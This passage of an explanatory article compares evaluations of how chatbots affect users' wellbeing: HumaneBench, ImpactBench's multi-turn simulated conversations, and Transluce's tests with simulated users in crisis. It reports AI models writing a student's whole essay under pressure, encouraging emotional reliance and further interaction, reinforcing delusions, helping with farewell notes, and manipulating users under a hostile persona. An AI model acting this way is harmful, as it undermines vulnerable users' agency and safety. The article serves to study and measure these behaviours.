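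Building Humane Technology might struggle to be that independent body. Rumage says it is also working out technical steps developers can take to make their models more humane. If it advised a developer and then certified the result, it would be judging its own advice. BSI, the British standards organisation, won't sell consultancy and certification to the same client where the two might conflict. Certifying Storytell.ai would be even harder to defend.

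Existing AI certificates have a different focus. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* combines a structured audit with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. It covers data privacy, security, safety, reliability and risks to society. A scheme from the engineering association IEEE covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Neither list includes emotional dependence or respect for users' time, so a humane certificate could fill a gap. It is less clear whether companies would pay for one. The Schwartz Reisman Institute (2024), at the University of Toronto, found limited market demand for AI certification and little investment in it.

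### ImpactBench: longer conversations and more behaviours

Anderson and Samandari have also called for "nutrition facts for AI". ImpactBench, which MIT Media Lab and its partners released in October 2026, already publishes a similar "AI Nutrition Label". It gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a B-minus overall and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 a C-plus. Both models get a D-minus for promoting users' agency, or ability to make their own decisions.

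Archiwaranguprok and colleagues built their test from 26 benchmarks, including HumaneBench, the Flourishing AI Benchmark and several on mental health. They turned these into 809 metrics, each describing one behaviour to look for, of which 460 are beneficial and 349 harmful. For each metric, a language model wrote three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model then played the user in a conversation of up to six turns with each of the ten tested models, for a total of 48,540 conversations.

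The simulated user follows a loose plan, such as mentioning a deadline at the third turn, but otherwise reacts to what the tested model writes. Repeated conversations differed in whether they covered the intended points 18.9% of the time without these planned moves and 6.1% of the time with them. The method therefore keeps some of the comparability that HumaneBench gets from sending every model the same message.

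The models showed the beneficial behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for one, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They differed much more on harms than on benefits. GPT-5.6 Terra avoided harmful behaviour 68.4% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash only 29.8%, while rates of beneficial behaviour ranged from 59.2% to 75.1%.

Learning was the weakest area. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 began by asking a student for ideas about a psychology paper. When the student pressed, it supplied a thesis, an outline and then the whole essay. A single-turn test would have scored only the first reply. In another conversation, Gemini 3.7 Flash at first sensibly distinguished its replies from a sister's understanding, but later called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

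ImpactBench also supports HumaneBench's finding that models do badly at respecting users' attention. Models avoided soliciting further interaction in only 1.7% of its conversations. These were stress tests with a persistent simulated user, so the figure doesn't show how often chatbots solicit further interaction in everyday use.

### What ImpactBench took from HumaneBench

An earlier project page by MIT Media Lab, USC and UC Berkeley attributed four principles to HumaneBench: equity, dignity, capabilities and attention. The scores on that page were synthetic and for demonstration only.

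The released version has 25 metrics from HumaneBench, 17 for benefits and eight for harms. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues name four of them in their review by outside experts: teaching a learner step by step, suggesting breaks, encouraging connections with other people, and correcting users who think they have an intimate relationship with the chatbot. None of the four is about equity, so it is unclear how much of that principle the released version retains.

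The team tested these metrics in its own conversations and doesn't describe a good or bad persona, so the results can't confirm or refute HumaneBench's finding about flips.

On the HumaneBench metrics, models showed the beneficial behaviours 64.4% of the time and avoided the harmful ones 34.0% of the time, both below the ImpactBench average. Claude Opus 5 showed the beneficial behaviours most often, at 75%, but avoided the harmful ones in only 33% of conversations. Grok 4.6 avoided the harmful behaviours most often, at 52%, although its predecessor Grok 4 had deteriorated under HumaneBench's bad persona. But each model had only 48 conversations across the eight metrics, and Grok 4.6 led GPT-5.6 Terra by one conversation.

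The expert review is the closest thing so far to an outside check on HumaneBench's ideas. The experts' majority verdict matched the LLM judge's 83.3% of the time, but the experts often disagreed with one another. Two experts chose the same verdict (pass, borderline or fail) only 44.4% of the time on step-by-step teaching, compared with 73.3% on whether the chatbot had corrected a false sense of intimacy. Some experts asked whether "real-world" connection should include friends online, and whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful.

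Some of this disagreement may come from ImpactBench's wording, and the experts saw only nine conversations per metric. Still, the disagreement is some evidence that HumaneBench's principles can be interpreted in more than one way.

ImpactBench is not fully independent of HumaneBench either. It grew out of the MIT workshop that Anderson attended, and MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* credits Building Humane Technology, Anderson and Mao with helping to contribute benchmarks. ImpactBench's use of HumaneBench shows that other researchers found the criteria worth adapting, though they had help from the people who wrote them.

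### Transluce: users in crisis

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a narrower evaluation in August 2026. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and had them talk to 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. This produced more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations, which LLM judges scored for 14 behaviours. Transluce defined the behaviours with a group of more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymised information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental-health support, which helped make the simulated users more realistic.

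Newer models did much better than older ones. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users reach human support. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

The remaining problems often arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Some models still helped with farewell notes or with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study* (2026).

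Some of these results agree with HumaneBench's, in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 deteriorated under the bad persona and GPT-5 held up. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* also found that, in the ChatGPT app, GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o did. But Claude Opus 4 did poorly in Transluce's test, while its close successor, Claude Opus 4.1, was one of the four models that held up in HumaneBench. Differences between the two versions may explain this, but a model that resists a hostile system prompt may still fail a user who is losing touch with reality.

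OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how their developer interfaces differ from their consumer apps, a comparison HumaneBench's makers did not make. Transluce found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from the banners that direct users to sources of help. This makes it more plausible that HumaneBench's baseline scores give some indication of how the apps people use behave, at least for those three developers.

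Transluce studied people in crisis, so its finding may not extend to conversations about payday loans or homework. It also could not test the older models in consumer apps, because developers had already withdrawn them. People who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT may therefore have had different safeguards from the ones in the test.

### What HumaneBench's instructions add

| | HumaneBench | ImpactBench | Transluce |
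|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 15 | 10 | 77 variants |
| Material | 800 single messages | 48,540 conversations of up to six turns | More than 50,000 multi-turn conversations |
| What it scores | Eight principles | 809 behaviours | 14 behaviours related to mental health |
| Main comparison | The same message under opposite instructions | Benefits and harms, teenagers and adults | Older and newer models, developer interfaces and apps |

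Unlike HumaneBench, the two later tests can show a model giving in to pressure from a user. ImpactBench also covers far more areas of life, and Transluce can compare how several generations of models handle the same kinds of crisis.

HumaneBench has the advantage of varying the instructions while keeping the user's message the same. A company building a companion app might be choosing between two models that treat users equally well by default. ImpactBench might give both the same grade, but HumaneBench could show that one would manipulate lonely users if the company told it to, while the other would mostly refuse. This difference matters to a regulator or a parent, who can't see the app's system prompt.

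Researchers could run ImpactBench's conversations under HumaneBench's three conditions to see whether a persona's effect changes over several replies. A model might resist the bad persona in its first reply but give in by the sixth, or a good persona might have less effect as the user keeps pushing.
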